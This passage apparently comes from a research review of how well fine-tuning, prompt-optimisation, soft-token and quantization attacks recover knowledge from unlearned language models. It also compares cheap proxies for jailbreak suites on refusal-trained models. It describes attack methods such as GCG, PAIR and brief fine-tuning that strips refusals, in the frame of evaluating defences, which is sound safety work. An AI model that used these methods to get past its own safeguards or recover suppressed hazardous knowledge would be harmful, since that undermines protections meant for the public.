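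An upper estimate is most useful when it is low. If fine-tuning recovered almost nothing from a model that otherwise worked well, a developer would have some reason to expect prompts to recover little too. Among the eight best checkpoints, only TAR's has a low tampering gain, and that model has trouble writing fluent text. Small gains from half-unlearned checkpoints are not reassuring either. The study therefore has very few cases that would reassure a developer, and many in which fine-tuning recovers a lot while prompts recover little.

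### Does greater access guarantee a higher score?

The argument for expecting the pattern to continue starts from how engineers test a structure, by putting it under more than its expected load. Casper made this comparison in 2024 and went further in 2025, arguing that resistance to brief fine-tuning can be the basis of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for a model whose weights stay private.

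The beam analogy works because loads lie on a single scale, so a beam that holds three tonnes will also hold one. It's not obvious that fine-tuning and prompts lie on a single scale, and some safeguards resist fine-tuning but fail against other attacks.

A further premise tries to supply the scale. An attacker who can change the weights can also leave them alone and send any prompt, so greater access can't leave the attacker worse off. Let S(w, p) be the score of a model with weights w and prompt p, and let w₀ be the unlearned model's weights. Then

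max over p of S(w₀, p) ≤ max over w and p of S(w, p)

This inequality always holds, because w₀ is one of the choices for w. But it's useless to an evaluator, because the right side is always close to 100%. An attacker who can change the weights without limit could make the model answer every question correctly.

The comparison is interesting only when training is limited, but the theorem does not apply in that case. An evaluator measures S(w₁, p₀), where w₁ is the result of a few training steps on a particular text and p₀ is the standard way of asking the question. The argument does not guarantee that this score is higher than S(w₀, p) for a cleverly chosen p, because the evaluator's attack changes the weights but does not use the clever prompt.

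A safety case therefore needs empirical evidence that a few steps of training, with settings the evaluator can find, recover at least as much as any prompt an attacker is likely to find. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cited Che and colleagues for the stronger claim that fine-tuning attacks "establish an upper bound" on other attacks because changing the weights gives the most flexibility. Flexibility alone doesn't establish that bound for attacks of limited strength.

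In measured results, attacks with more access to the model often don't score higher than attacks with less. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, the best prompt attack on one unlearned version of Zephyr scored 41.4%, while the plain questions scored 45.6%. The best possible prompt would score at least as high as the plain question, since an attacker can always send the plain question, but a test tries only some prompts, so the best of those can score lower.

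The results of Łucki and colleagues show how narrow the margin can be. They fine-tuned on five passages from the unlearned field and compared the result with an optimised prompt:

| Model | Before the attack | Optimised prompt | Fine-tuning on five passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 53.9% | 62.4% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 46.0% | 47.4% |
| Refusal-trained | 27.9% | 49.0% | 57.3% |

Fine-tuning recovered more than prompting on all three models. This independently supports the pattern, with a stronger prompt attack and a different base model. On the NPO model, though, fine-tuning led by 1.4 points, or about 18 of 1,273 questions, and a slightly better prompt would have reversed the order. On the RMU model, removing directions from the activations reached 64.7%, so fine-tuning on five passages was not an upper estimate for activation attacks.

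More training would have widened fine-tuning's lead over prompts. Ten passages of harmless biology brought the NPO model to 52.7%, and a thousand fully restored all three models. Training on more passages makes the upper estimate less likely to be too low, but it also makes it harder to know whether the attack uncovered old knowledge or taught the model something new.

Prompt attacks are improving as well. The five that Che and colleagues ran gained at most 14 points on the best checkpoints. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* reports that the best prompt attack on a Llama-3-8B model unlearned with OrthoGrad raised the score by 35 points, from 27.4% to 62.5%. That is more than the best tampering attack gained on four of the eight methods in the earlier table. The models are different, and fine-tuning might recover more from the OrthoGrad model. But the average gap of 29 points between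 tampering and prompts depends heavily on which prompts the evaluator tried.

### When there is nothing to recover

The original Llama model is a clear exception to the upper estimate. The best prompt attack raised its score from 70% to 75%, but the best tampering attack reached only 71%.

The likely reason is that the attacks used different training material. The team optimised the prompts on 64 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio, so the search could find text that helps a model take this kind of test. The fine-tuning attacks used ordinary passages, mostly from biology papers. Such training can undo suppression, but the original model had no suppression to undo, and a few dozen passages won't teach it much new biology.

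The original model isn't one of the 65, so it doesn't count against the 64-of-65 result, but it suggests that other exceptions would appear among models that have barely begun to unlearn. Fine-tuning has almost nothing to restore in those models, while a prompt can still add a few points through better test-taking. Fine-tuning therefore gives an upper estimate of how much suppressed knowledge prompts recover, but not of every improvement a prompt can produce. Running the same prompt on the original model gives a rough measure of the improvement that doesn't come from recovered knowledge.

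### Recovering knowledge or supplying it

If fine-tuning teaches the model new facts, the upper estimate still holds but is higher than it needs to be. The developer may then reject an unlearning method that worked, because the attack put back knowledge the method had removed. Someone who can only send text to a hosted model cannot repeat that training.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to separate the two explanations. Suppose a model has unlearned the years of many historical events. If the attacker retrains it on the dates of some events and it then gets the dates of the others right, the training can't have supplied the second group of dates. The procedure has four steps:

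1. Choose facts that nobody could work out from one another, and split them at random into a training set T and a test set V.
2. Unlearn both sets.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T only.
4. Measure its accuracy on V.

The experiments used 628 questions for T and 157 for V, and tried several learning rates. Besides dates, they covered broad school and professional subjects and a filtered version of WMDP. The filtering was necessary because some WMDP questions rely on the same information, so training on one could teach the model the answer to another.

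To score the result, they compared the unlearned model with the original after the same retraining:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on V / original model's accuracy on V

This comparison matters because practice with multiple-choice questions can help either model. For knowledge from pretraining (initial training on large amounts of text), the recovery rate was at least 88% under all three unlearning methods tested, with settings that preserved general performance. This rate somewhat overstates the attack's success, since a model that only guesses also gets some questions right. If the original model scores 70% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 61.6%, which is 81% of the distance from guessing (25%) to the original score. Even so, most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

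Deeb and Roger also checked that the training did not leak the answers. They invented a list of names and birth years, took a model that had never seen any of them, and fine-tuned it on four fifths of the list. Its accuracy on the remaining fifth was at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate below 35% when the model was first taught the invented birthdays and then made to unlearn them, so the test does not always produce a high recovery rate. The result also suggests that knowledge from brief extra training is easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, and that benchmarks of invented facts may overstate how well unlearning works.

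A low recovery rate is harder to interpret, because retraining on some facts might not uncover the others if the unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model. Deeb and Roger tried to build a difficult case by teaching a model birthdays in the first half of its layers, then suppressing some of them by changing the second half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on part of the list brought it back to 83%. This is encouraging, but a deliberately constructed model may hide facts differently from an ordinary unlearned one. The test also doesn't work for abilities such as programming, which don't split into independent facts.

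Che and colleagues did not separate their training text from the test in this way. Still, their attacks used so little training that teaching is an unlikely explanation for most of the gains. The 64 passages in the single-step attack contained at most 512 tokens each, or about 26 tokens for every WMDP-Bio question, and they came from the harmless part of the biology text. It's hard to see how one update on so little material could teach enough virology to gain 25 points. Teaching is a more plausible explanation for the gains in the runs on 400 passages, some of which came from the hazardous part.

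The speed of fine-tuning is a clue to whether a model still has the knowledge, because models learn partly familiar facts faster. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports that what a model had partly encoded before fine-tuning strongly influenced how quickly it learned pairs of medical terms and their identifiers. Deeb and Roger pointed out that speed alone is weak evidence, because nobody knows how many steps a model without the knowledge would have needed. Some defences also slow fine-tuning without removing any knowledge. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a formal framework for distinguishing teaching from elicitation, which may eventually replace such rules of thumb.

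Fine-tuning attacks need a control even when the training and test facts are carefully separated. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on some multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. The model was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have learned about them beforehand, yet its accuracy rose on questions it had not seen. The questions evidently shared patterns that helped the model choose answers. The same rise in an unlearned model would have looked like recovered knowledge. Evaluators can correct for this by running the same attack on a model that never learned the facts, as Deeb and Roger did, and counting only the unlearned model's additional gain.

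### Inputs that force an answer

Attacks that don't change the weights can also cause false alarms. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied an attack that adds a few positions to the embedding layer and adjusts their values until the model produces a chosen text. Unlike ordinary tokens, these "soft tokens" don't have to correspond to any word.

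On TOFU, the attack needed about three soft tokens per answer, whether or not the model had learned the answers. The average for Llama-2 was 2.95 after training on TOFU, between 3.06 and 3.40 after unlearning it, and 3.07 for the original model, which had never seen the fictitious authors. Chen and colleagues then made models produce random characters, which no training text would contain. One soft token was enough for 150 characters, and ten for more than 400. An attack this strong would appear to recover a fact from a model that had never known it.

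Chen and colleagues trained a separate attack for each prompt, however, whereas all eleven attacks on the 65 models were universal. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, gives a formula for the difference:

t = κfa / n

Here t is the number of output tokens that an attacker can dictate, a is the number of input positions whose activations the attacker controls, f is the share of each activation that the attacker may change, and n is the number of texts on which the same change has to work. The constant κ depends on the model. If an attacker who controls one position can dictate 100 tokens on a single text, a single change that has to work on 1,273 questions lets the attacker dictate only 0.08 of a token on each.

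Limited capacity doesn't fully prevent an attack from storing answers, because choosing one of four letters takes much less control than dictating an arbitrary token, and the activation attacks in the study acted on a whole sentence. The search used only 64 questions, which is a better safeguard because it had no access to the answers to the other 1,200 or so and could not have stored them in the attack.

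The same reply applies to an objection about ordinary prompts. Feng and colleagues calculated that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits of information, roughly enough to encode the answers behind a score of 55% on WMDP-Bio. They concluded that the optimised prompt of Łucki and colleagues might have supplied the answers itself. But the search for that prompt used only six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits, so it had no access to the remaining answers and could not have encoded them in the prompt.

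Feng and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on the WMDP-Bio test until it had memorised the questions, then used seven of those questions to optimise a prompt against it. The prompt raised the ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%, although that model had unlearned nothing. The memorised answers may have leaked into the prompt during the search, or the prompt may have made the model better at taking the test. Optimising another prompt against the ordinary model would help to separate these explanations. Either way, an evaluator who saw a gain as large as 14 points in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for recovered knowledge.

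The gain can also disappear when the evaluator asks for the answer differently. The prompt that raised the RMU model's accuracy to 53.9% on answer letters gave only 26.3% when Feng and colleagues had the model write out its answers. Fine-tuning likewise restored the original accuracy on letters but failed to do so when they scored the models by the probability of each answer's full text, particularly for models unlearned with NPO. The 64-of-65 result used only answer letters, so it gives no upper estimate for written answers, which are what someone seeking help with a weapon would need.

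## Fine-tuning on related and on unrelated text

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) reported that relearning can succeed with only a small part of the unlearned data, or with related public text. Unrelated data can work too. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues studied image classifiers whose accuracy on unlearned examples had fallen to about 50%. Training only on the examples the classifiers were meant to keep restored that accuracy to nearly 100%.

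These attacks recover different amounts from the same models, so fine-tuning attacks can't be treated as a single predictor. Two studies of the same base model disagree about which kind better predicts the success of prompt attacks. In the 65-model study, unrelated fine-tuning tracked prompt attacks better than relearning did. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) found the reverse. The most likely reason is that half of the models in the second study could barely write an answer, though the studies also differ in several other ways that could matter.

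### Twelve methods in three families

In a benchmark first posted in October 2025, Fan and colleagues removed biosecurity knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with twelve methods, which they sorted into three families. Divergence-driven methods push the model's predictions on hazardous text away from the original model's. Representation misalignment methods push its activations on that text away from the original's. Rejection-based methods train the model to decline to answer hazardous questions, for example by saying "I don't know".

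The last column of the table gives the share of questions on which the model wrote out the correct answer. The original model's share was 0.70.

| Family | Method | What the training does | Written-answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence-driven | GradDiff | Raises the prediction error on hazardous text and lowers it on harmless text | 0.03 |
| | NPO | Treats hazardous text as a response to avoid | 0.02 |
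| | SimNPO | Does the same without comparing against the original model | 0.00 |
| | NPO+SAM | Adds protection against small changes to the weights | 0.00 |
| | NPO+IRM | Adds protection against later training on other tasks | 0.00 |
| Representation misalignment | RMU | Steers activations on hazardous text towards a random vector | 0.16 |
| | RR | Turns those activations away from their original direction | 0.18 |
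| | RMU+LAT | Adds disturbances to the activations during RMU training | 0.21 |
| | TAR | Trains against a simulated fine-tuning attacker | 0.00 |
| Rejection-based | ELM | Imitates a model prompted to act like a novice | 0.38 |
| | DPO | Teaches the model to prefer a rejection to the real answer | 0.24 |
| | IDK+AP | Trains rejections on hazardous questions and normal answers elsewhere | 0.07 |

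NPO (negative preference optimisation) matters most for the disagreement. The crudest divergence-driven method is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training backwards and makes the hazardous text less and less probable, often until the model collapses. NPO minimises

loss = −(2/β) log σ(−β log(π/π₀))

where π is the probability the model now gives the hazardous text, π₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and β is a constant. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Differentiating the loss shows that each NPO update is a gradient-ascent update multiplied by

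2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β)

This factor is 1 at the start, when π equals π₀, and shrinks towards 0 as π falls. NPO therefore slows down as it succeeds, but it can still do a lot of damage before it slows.

The team attacked each model in three ways:

- Relearning took 100 steps on the hazardous text, with four passages per step.
- Unrelated fine-tuning took 250 steps of 32 examples, at the same learning rate. The examples came from GSM8K (school maths problems), SST-2 (film reviews to label as positive or negative) or MNLI (pairs of sentences, where the model judges whether one follows from the other).
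- The prompt attack was an enhanced version of GCG.

### What each attack recovered

Relearning on 400 passages recovered more than fine-tuning on 8,000 unrelated examples. Both used the same learning rate, so relearning's advantage must come from the content of the passages.

The ranking of methods also differed between the two attacks. Among the methods with no built-in protection, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO generally resisted relearning better than RMU, RR, ELM and DPO. This order could reverse under unrelated fine-tuning, where NPO did worse than RMU on multiple-choice questions. Among the rejection-based methods, DPO held up best against unrelated fine-tuning but not consistently against relearning.

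The reversal may not be stable. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a small project, fine-tuned six published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. The table leaves out two that had extra protection. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio. MMLU measures general knowledge.

| Method | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
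| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| IDK+AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |

Here RMU regained 41.4 points and NPO only 22.5, the opposite of what Fan and colleagues found. The RMU model came from Scale AI and the others from OPTML, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gap. A claim that NPO is weaker than RMU against unrelated fine-tuning therefore applies to the particular models tested and may not hold for other models trained with the same methods.

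In the same project, whether NPO or RMU recovered more depended on the attack, although the models were nearly the same for both attacks. Removing a direction from the activations recovered 64% of what NPO had lost and 57% of what RMU had lost. Training on GSM8K recovered 48% for NPO and 92% for RMU.

In the larger benchmark, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO also resisted the optimised prompt better than the representation methods did. ELM had almost no resistance to it, while IDK+AP's score hardly changed. Across the twelve models, resistance to the prompt was more closely related to resistance to relearning than to resistance to unrelated fine-tuning.

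Twelve models are too few to be confident of this. Suppose the prompt attack correlated at 0.7 with relearning and 0.4 with unrelated fine-tuning, and the two kinds of fine-tuning correlated at 0.5 with each other. With twelve independent models, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the two true correlations were equal.

### Damaged models can look robust

Fan and colleagues suggest that the success of prompts correlates with the success of relearning because both are worst-case attacks that draw on data from the unlearned field. The 65-model study by Che and colleagues is evidence against this. They also optimised prompts on biology questions and ran relearning on biology papers, yet the success of the prompts correlated more strongly with that of fine-tuning on Wikipedia than with that of relearning on the papers. Their hand-written prompt involved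 no automated search over biology questions, but its success still correlated strongly with that of the prompts that did.

Fan and colleagues also suggest that divergence-driven methods resist prompts because they have damaged the model's ability to generate text. The written-answer scores support this. The questions still listed four options, and two worked examples showed the model how to write one out, so a model that picked an option at random and copied it would score about 0.25. RMU, RR, RMU+LAT and DPO all score near or somewhat below that level. A score of 0.00 can't come from missing knowledge alone, because a model without the knowledge that could still write would be right about a quarter of the time.

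Six of the twelve models, TAR and all five divergence-driven models, scored 0.03 or less. IDK+AP's 0.07 is less worrying because its training rewards refusing to choose. In one example, when asked about virus synthesis, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string, while the RMU model wrote a partly grammatical sentence that didn't answer the question. Both picked the same wrong letter on the multiple-choice version, so the usual test would have given them the same score.

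The models' raw scores for each possible next token support the same conclusion. NPO lowered the scores of all four answer letters to similar values and gave nonsense tokens much higher scores. RMU kept a pattern closer to the original model's but changed the ranking of the letters. A prompt may restore the original ranking more easily when the letters have been reordered than when their scores are nearly equal, though nobody has tested this directly.

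The GradDiff model is the clearest case of general damage in the GSM8K project. Before the attack it scored 24.9% on MMLU, no better than guessing, so its low WMDP-Bio score was not evidence that it had lost biology knowledge in particular. Training on maths problems raised both scores by almost 30 points, so much of the gain on biology probably came from a general recovery of the model's abilities.

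The NPO model's MMLU score was 54.6% before the attack and 52.8% after, so it could still answer multiple-choice questions, and its 22.5-point gain on biology wasn't part of a general recovery. The text it generated stayed incoherent throughout. An attack can therefore raise a multiple-choice score even when the model's writing is damaged, and that damage can't be the whole reason NPO resists prompts.

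Still, damage could produce the pattern across the twelve models. A prompt can't repair a broken model, and 400 passages of biology may not either, but thousands of examples with clear questions and answers might. The broken models would then gain little from prompts and relearning but a lot from unrelated fine-tuning. Relearning would appear to predict prompt attacks because both fail on the broken models, even if it didn't predict them on the working ones.

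### Why the two studies could disagree

The studies share a base model and six of their methods, but not much else.

| | Fan and colleagues | Che and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 12, one per method | 65, from eight methods |
| Divergence-driven methods | 5 of 12 | 1 of 8 |
| Prompt attacks | An enhanced GCG | Five, including GCG |
| Relearning text | 400 hazardous passages | 64 or 400 passages, hazardous or harmless biology |
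| Relearning steps | 100 | 1 to 50 |
| Unrelated text | 8,000 examples from GSM8K, SST-2 or MNLI | 400 Wikipedia passages |
| Unrelated steps | 250 | 50 |
| What the correlation compares | Scores after the attacks | Attack gains |
| Weighting | None mentioned | By unlearning score |

The mix of models and the weighting seem to matter most. Che and colleagues did not test NPO, and their one divergence-driven method, GradDiff, had very little weight, as NPO probably would have too. Fan and colleagues report a WMDP score of 0.28 and an MMLU score of 0.46 for one NPO model. If its other general scores fell as far as GradDiff's did in the 65-model study, its unlearning score would be only about 0.06.

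Seven invented models show how much this can matter. Models 1 to 4 work normally. Models 5 to 7 are damaged and gain little from prompts or relearning but a lot from unrelated fine-tuning. All gains are in percentage points.

| Model | Weight | Prompt gain | Relearning gain | Unrelated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 34 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 34 | 26 |
| 4 | 1 | 14 | 40 | 34 |
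| 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 1 | 12 | 26 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 2 | 8 | 28 |

If every model counts equally, prompt gains correlate more strongly with relearning (0.68) than with unrelated fine-tuning (0.37), as in the twelve-method benchmark. With the weights, the correlations are 0.34 and 0.85, the same order as in the 65-model study. The attacks are the same in both calculations, so the reversal comes from the weighting. The weighted correlations are better for comparing usable models because they discount damaged models, which nobody would deploy.

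Comparing post-attack scores may also have affected the results. A method that barely unlearns scores high before and after every attack, so poor unlearning can look like agreement between attacks. This would tend to raise both correlations in the twelve-method benchmark, and it's not obvious which would rise more.

Both teams used Wikipedia text during unlearning as the material the model should preserve, so when Che and colleagues chose Wikipedia as the unrelated text for fine-tuning, they were in effect continuing the unlearning run without the forget term. This is close to what Siddiqui and colleagues did with image classifiers, and it tests whether the forgetting lasts once nothing enforces it. In the other benchmark, the unrelated text was GSM8K, which was new to eleven of the twelve models. The exception was NPO+IRM, which used GSM8K during unlearning as the task its forgetting had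 to survive, so its GSM8K result does not test fine-tuning on unfamiliar text.

The term "unrelated" is imprecise, because text on a different topic can still undo unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites a result from Deeb and Roger in which fine-tuning on subjects such as chemistry undid the unlearning of business questions. The paper identifies syntax, the way sentences are put together, as the main cause of recovery, whereas most earlier work credited a shared topic. If that's right, maths problems and film reviews could differ as attacks for reasons unrelated to how far each is from biology.

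The format of the training data can also matter for some models. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) reports that, for models unlearned with its own method, which unlearns the data in stages, training on raw text recovered more of the unlearned knowledge than training on multiple-choice questions did. Models unlearned in the standard way didn't show this difference. Both of the larger studies used raw text in their relearning attacks, so format probably doesn't explain why they disagree.

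The amount of training is a more plausible cause. Unrelated fine-tuning can restore nearly all the unlearned knowledge if it runs long enough, as relearning often did in the 65-model study, and its gains then poorly predict resistance to prompts. Training on GSM8K raised the RMU model's score to 69.5%, less than four points below the original. Fine-tuning on 400 Wikipedia passages may restore only the most weakly suppressed knowledge, which prompts can also recover, while 8,000 examples restore much more.

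The prompt attacks differ as well. In the 65-model study, unrelated fine-tuning clustered with the prompt attacks that don't use gradients, and Fan and colleagues used one that does. Prompt attacks correlated strongly with each other, but this leaves more room for disagreement than one might expect. If unrelated fine-tuning correlates at 0.8 with a hand-written prompt, and that prompt correlates at 0.78 with GCG, then the correlation between unrelated fine-tuning and GCG must be at least

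0.8 × 0.78 − √[(1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.78²)] = 0.25

So unrelated fine-tuning could be a good predictor of one prompt attack and a poor predictor of another.

Both teams released models, so other researchers could settle much of this. The easiest check, which needs no new attacks, is to calculate unweighted correlations for the 65 models and to recalculate those for the twelve without the six models that can't write. If relearning overtakes unrelated fine-tuning in the first calculation, or loses its lead in the second, damaged models are probably responsible. But the second calculation would use only six models, so a null result there would mean little.

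A better experiment would run the same attacks on both collections. It would fine-tune every model on Wikipedia and on GSM8K, with 400 and with 8,000 examples of each, and compare the gains with those from relearning, GCG and a hand-written prompt. If gains from Wikipedia predict prompt gains better than gains from the same number of GSM8K examples, the choice of text matters. If gains from 400 examples predict them better than gains from 8,000 examples of the same text, the amount of training matters. The analysis should separate models that can write from those that can't, because the damaged models could otherwise determine the result again.

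### Quantization depends on the benchmark

Quantization changes a model's weights without training. It rounds each weight to one of a small number of values so that it can be stored in fewer bits, usually to save memory. With 8 bits there are 256 values and with 4 bits only 16, so over the same range the 4-bit values are 17 times further apart.

Rounding can undo unlearning that moved the weights only slightly. Suppose unlearning moved a weight by a tenth of the distance between adjacent 4-bit values. About nine times in ten, the unlearned weight and the original will round to the same value, erasing that part of the unlearning. At 8 bits, the same movement is 1.7 times the distance between adjacent values, so the two weights always round to different values.

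Fan and colleagues quantized NPO and RMU models on WMDP and MUSE Books, a benchmark in which a model learns a set of books through extra training and then has to unlearn them. For MUSE, the table gives scores on questions about the unlearned books and about material the model should have kept.

| | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, unlearned books | 2.10 | 2.12 | 30.30 |
| NPO, material to keep | 55.31 | 52.89 | 48.79 |
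| RMU, unlearned books | 24.44 | 24.06 | 8.16 |
| RMU, material to keep | 59.55 | 55.80 | 25.84 |
| NPO, WMDP accuracy | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| RMU, WMDP accuracy | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

On MUSE Books, quantizing the NPO model to 4 bits brought back much of what NPO had hidden, while quantizing it to 8 bits had almost no effect, as expected from the rounding argument. The RMU model's scores fell on both the unlearned books and the material it should have kept. Quantization damaged that model generally, so its lower score on the unlearned books doesn't indicate better unlearning.

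The same attack failed on WMDP. Fan and colleagues concluded that removing general knowledge is more robust to quantization than removing particular texts, but the strength of the unlearning could also explain the result. The NPO model scored only 0.46 on MMLU after unlearning WMDP, against 0.60 for RMU, which suggests that NPO changed the model a lot. Changes that large would survive rounding on any benchmark. Comparing the size of the weight changes with the rounding step would help separate the two explanations.

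An evaluator can't assume that quantization predicts the success of other attacks equally well on every benchmark. On MUSE Books, quantization exposed a serious weakness in NPO. On WMDP, it left NPO's score unchanged and lowered RMU's by one point, so an evaluator could not use the results to rank the two models or to detect that they were vulnerable. Yet training on school maths problems raised a different NPO model's score on WMDP-Bio by 22.5 points.

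## Cheap attacks as predictors for safety-trained models

Refusal-trained models still have all their knowledge, whereas evaluators of an unlearned model don't know how much is left for an attack to recover. Two studies have looked for easily run tests that predict how well other attacks work on refusal-trained models. Che and colleagues found no clear relationship between the success of tampering attacks and that of ordinary prompt attacks across nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Another team found that harmful requests with no attack added ranked 33 models in much the same order as a large suite of prompt attacks.

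An evaluator who only needs a ranking could therefore save a lot of computing time. However, the success rate of plain requests is a poor guide to how often the suite succeeds. Both studies also counted successes with automated judges, which make more mistakes than earlier tests suggested.

### Attacking a refusal

An attack on a refusal-trained model only has to get the model to help, not recover or teach it any facts, and this can take very little training. Che and colleagues fine-tuned the nine models on 16 or 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests, for between 2 and 16 steps, and they cite earlier work that jailbroke GPT-3.5 with ten examples. So few examples can't contain the answers to a wide range of harmful requests. This mostly rules out the possibility that fine-tuning supplies the knowledge, a possibility that complicates the results for unlearning.

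The room for gains also varies less among safety-trained models. Unlike half-unlearned models, those that refuse nearly every plain request all start with success rates close to zero.

Attacks on safety-trained models are harder to score, because a person or an automated grader has to judge whether a free-form response to a harmful request counts as help, whereas WMDP-Bio has an answer key.

### Nine versions of one model

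Developers had trained eight of the nine models to refuse harmful requests, with methods that ranged from training on ordinary refusal examples to training against a simulated attacker. The ninth was an "uncensored" version trained to comply with any request. Che and colleagues ran their eleven attacks on all nine and scored the responses with StrongREJECT, an automated grader.

| | 65 unlearned models | Nine versions of Llama |
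|---|---|---|
| Variation that three components explain | 89% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks | 64 of 65 models | 8 of 9 models |
| Correlation between tampering and those prompt attacks | Fairly strong for four of six tampering attacks | None clear |

The 96% comes from the same principal component analysis as the 89%, but it is weaker evidence of a shared pattern because nine models can't differ in more than eight independent ways. Even if eleven attacks were unrelated and varied equally, three components would explain a little over 70% of the variation in a typical sample of nine models, compared with 27% in an unlimited sample.

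The upper estimate held on all eight models that had refusals to remove. It failed only on the uncensored model, where fine-tuning had almost nothing left to unlock, as with the original Llama model in the unlearning experiments. But eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 37%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

Nine models are also too few to rule out a correlation. If the true correlation between a tampering attack and a prompt attack were 0.6, a sample of nine would reach conventional statistical significance only about 40% of the time. Che and colleagues attributed the lack of clear evidence to the small sample.

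A different prompt attack, Cascade, did tend to succeed more on models where tampering attacks succeeded more. Cascade is a proprietary attack from the company Haize Labs that holds a conversation with the model over several turns, whereas the other attacks used a single exchange.

One model could account for much of this correlation. Fine-tuning and Cascade were the most effective attacks on the refusal-trained models, but neither could gain much on the uncensored model, which already complied. Suppose two attacks each gain an average of 60 points on eight models, with a standard deviation of 15, and nothing on the ninth. Even if their gains were uncorrelated across the eight, they would correlate at about 0.64 across all nine. The uncensored model would stand out less if the comparison were with weaker prompt attacks, because their gains on several other models might also be small. Recalculating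 the correlation between fine-tuning and Cascade without the uncensored model would show how much of it remains.

Cascade also shows that brief fine-tuning is not a safe upper limit on the success of prompt attacks. The tampering attacks generally did not succeed more often than Cascade, so an evaluator who relied on that limit would have underestimated an existing prompt attack. More fine-tuning might have raised the tampering attacks' success rate above Cascade's. But the result for eight of nine models depends on the team's choice of five prompt attacks, none of which used a conversation.

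### A suite of 727 prompts

In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on 33 open models. These included versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi, and several were checkpoints the team saved while giving Llama-3-8B-Instruct extra safety training.

They attacked every model with six methods on each of 300 harmful requests. Three of the methods, GCG, BEAST and PAIR, were also among the eleven attacks in the unlearning experiments. The other three were AmpleGCG (a model that writes GCG-style text), AutoDAN (which combines and mutates prompts) and a set of human-written templates. Together the six methods produced 727 prompts per request, or more than seven million attempts across all models. A request counted as a success if any of its prompts worked.

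The team then tried to predict this rate with three much cheaper measurements:

- Sending the plain request and recording one response.
- Writing the start of a compliant answer and letting the model continue it. Some companies allow this on hosted models.
- Running an embedding attack, which requires the model's weights.

The suite took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on an Nvidia H100 GPU. The plain request and the pre-written start each took about one second, and the embedding attack took about five. Running 300 requests on one model would therefore take about six days with the suite, 25 minutes with the embedding attack, and five minutes with either the plain request or the pre-written start.

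The table shows how well each measurement tracked the suite. The last column gives the share of model pairs that the measurement and the suite put in the same order, calculated from the Kendall correlation τ, another measure of agreement between rankings. If there are no ties, this share is (1 + τ)/2.

| Predictor | Pearson, versions of Llama-3-8B | Spearman, versions of Llama-3-8B | Pearson, across families | Spearman, across families | Pairs in the same order, across families |
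|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.62 | At least as high as the others | Small | 0.94 | 92% |
| Pre-written start | Above 0.62 | No higher than the plain request's | Higher than the plain request's | Probably 0.79 | Probably 81% |
| Embedding attack | Above 0.62 | No higher than the plain request's | Higher than the plain request's | Probably 0.90 | Probably 87% |

Beyer and colleagues report 0.79 and 0.90 for "the other two" methods but don't say in the text which value belongs to which method. The 0.79 is probably for the pre-written start, which they call generally inferior to the alternatives.

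Their abstract is easy to misread because it reports a Pearson correlation of 0.87 and a Spearman correlation of 0.94 for plain requests and embedding attacks together, though no single predictor seems to have achieved both. The 0.94 is the plain request's value across families, where its Pearson correlation was small, so the 0.87 probably belongs to the embedding attack. In the abstract of the workshop version, Beyer and colleagues give 0.86 and 0.97. The saving of "three orders of magnitude" also fits the plain request better than the embedding attack, which takes about 350 times less compute than the suite.

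### Good ranking, poor forecasts

The plain request ranks models best even though it is the weakest of the three methods. Across families, it generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models where the suite succeeded on nearly every request. Most differences in the suite's success rate therefore correspond to tiny differences in the plain request's.

An attacker with many attempts would produce this pattern. Suppose that the 727 prompts, many of which resemble each other, amount to 60 independent attempts, each with the plain request's chance of success p. Then

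suite success = 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁰

For five invented models, this gives:

| Model | Plain request succeeds | Suite succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33% | 18% |
| B | 1% | 45% |
| C | 2% | 70% |
| D | 5% | 95% |
| E | 40% | 100% |

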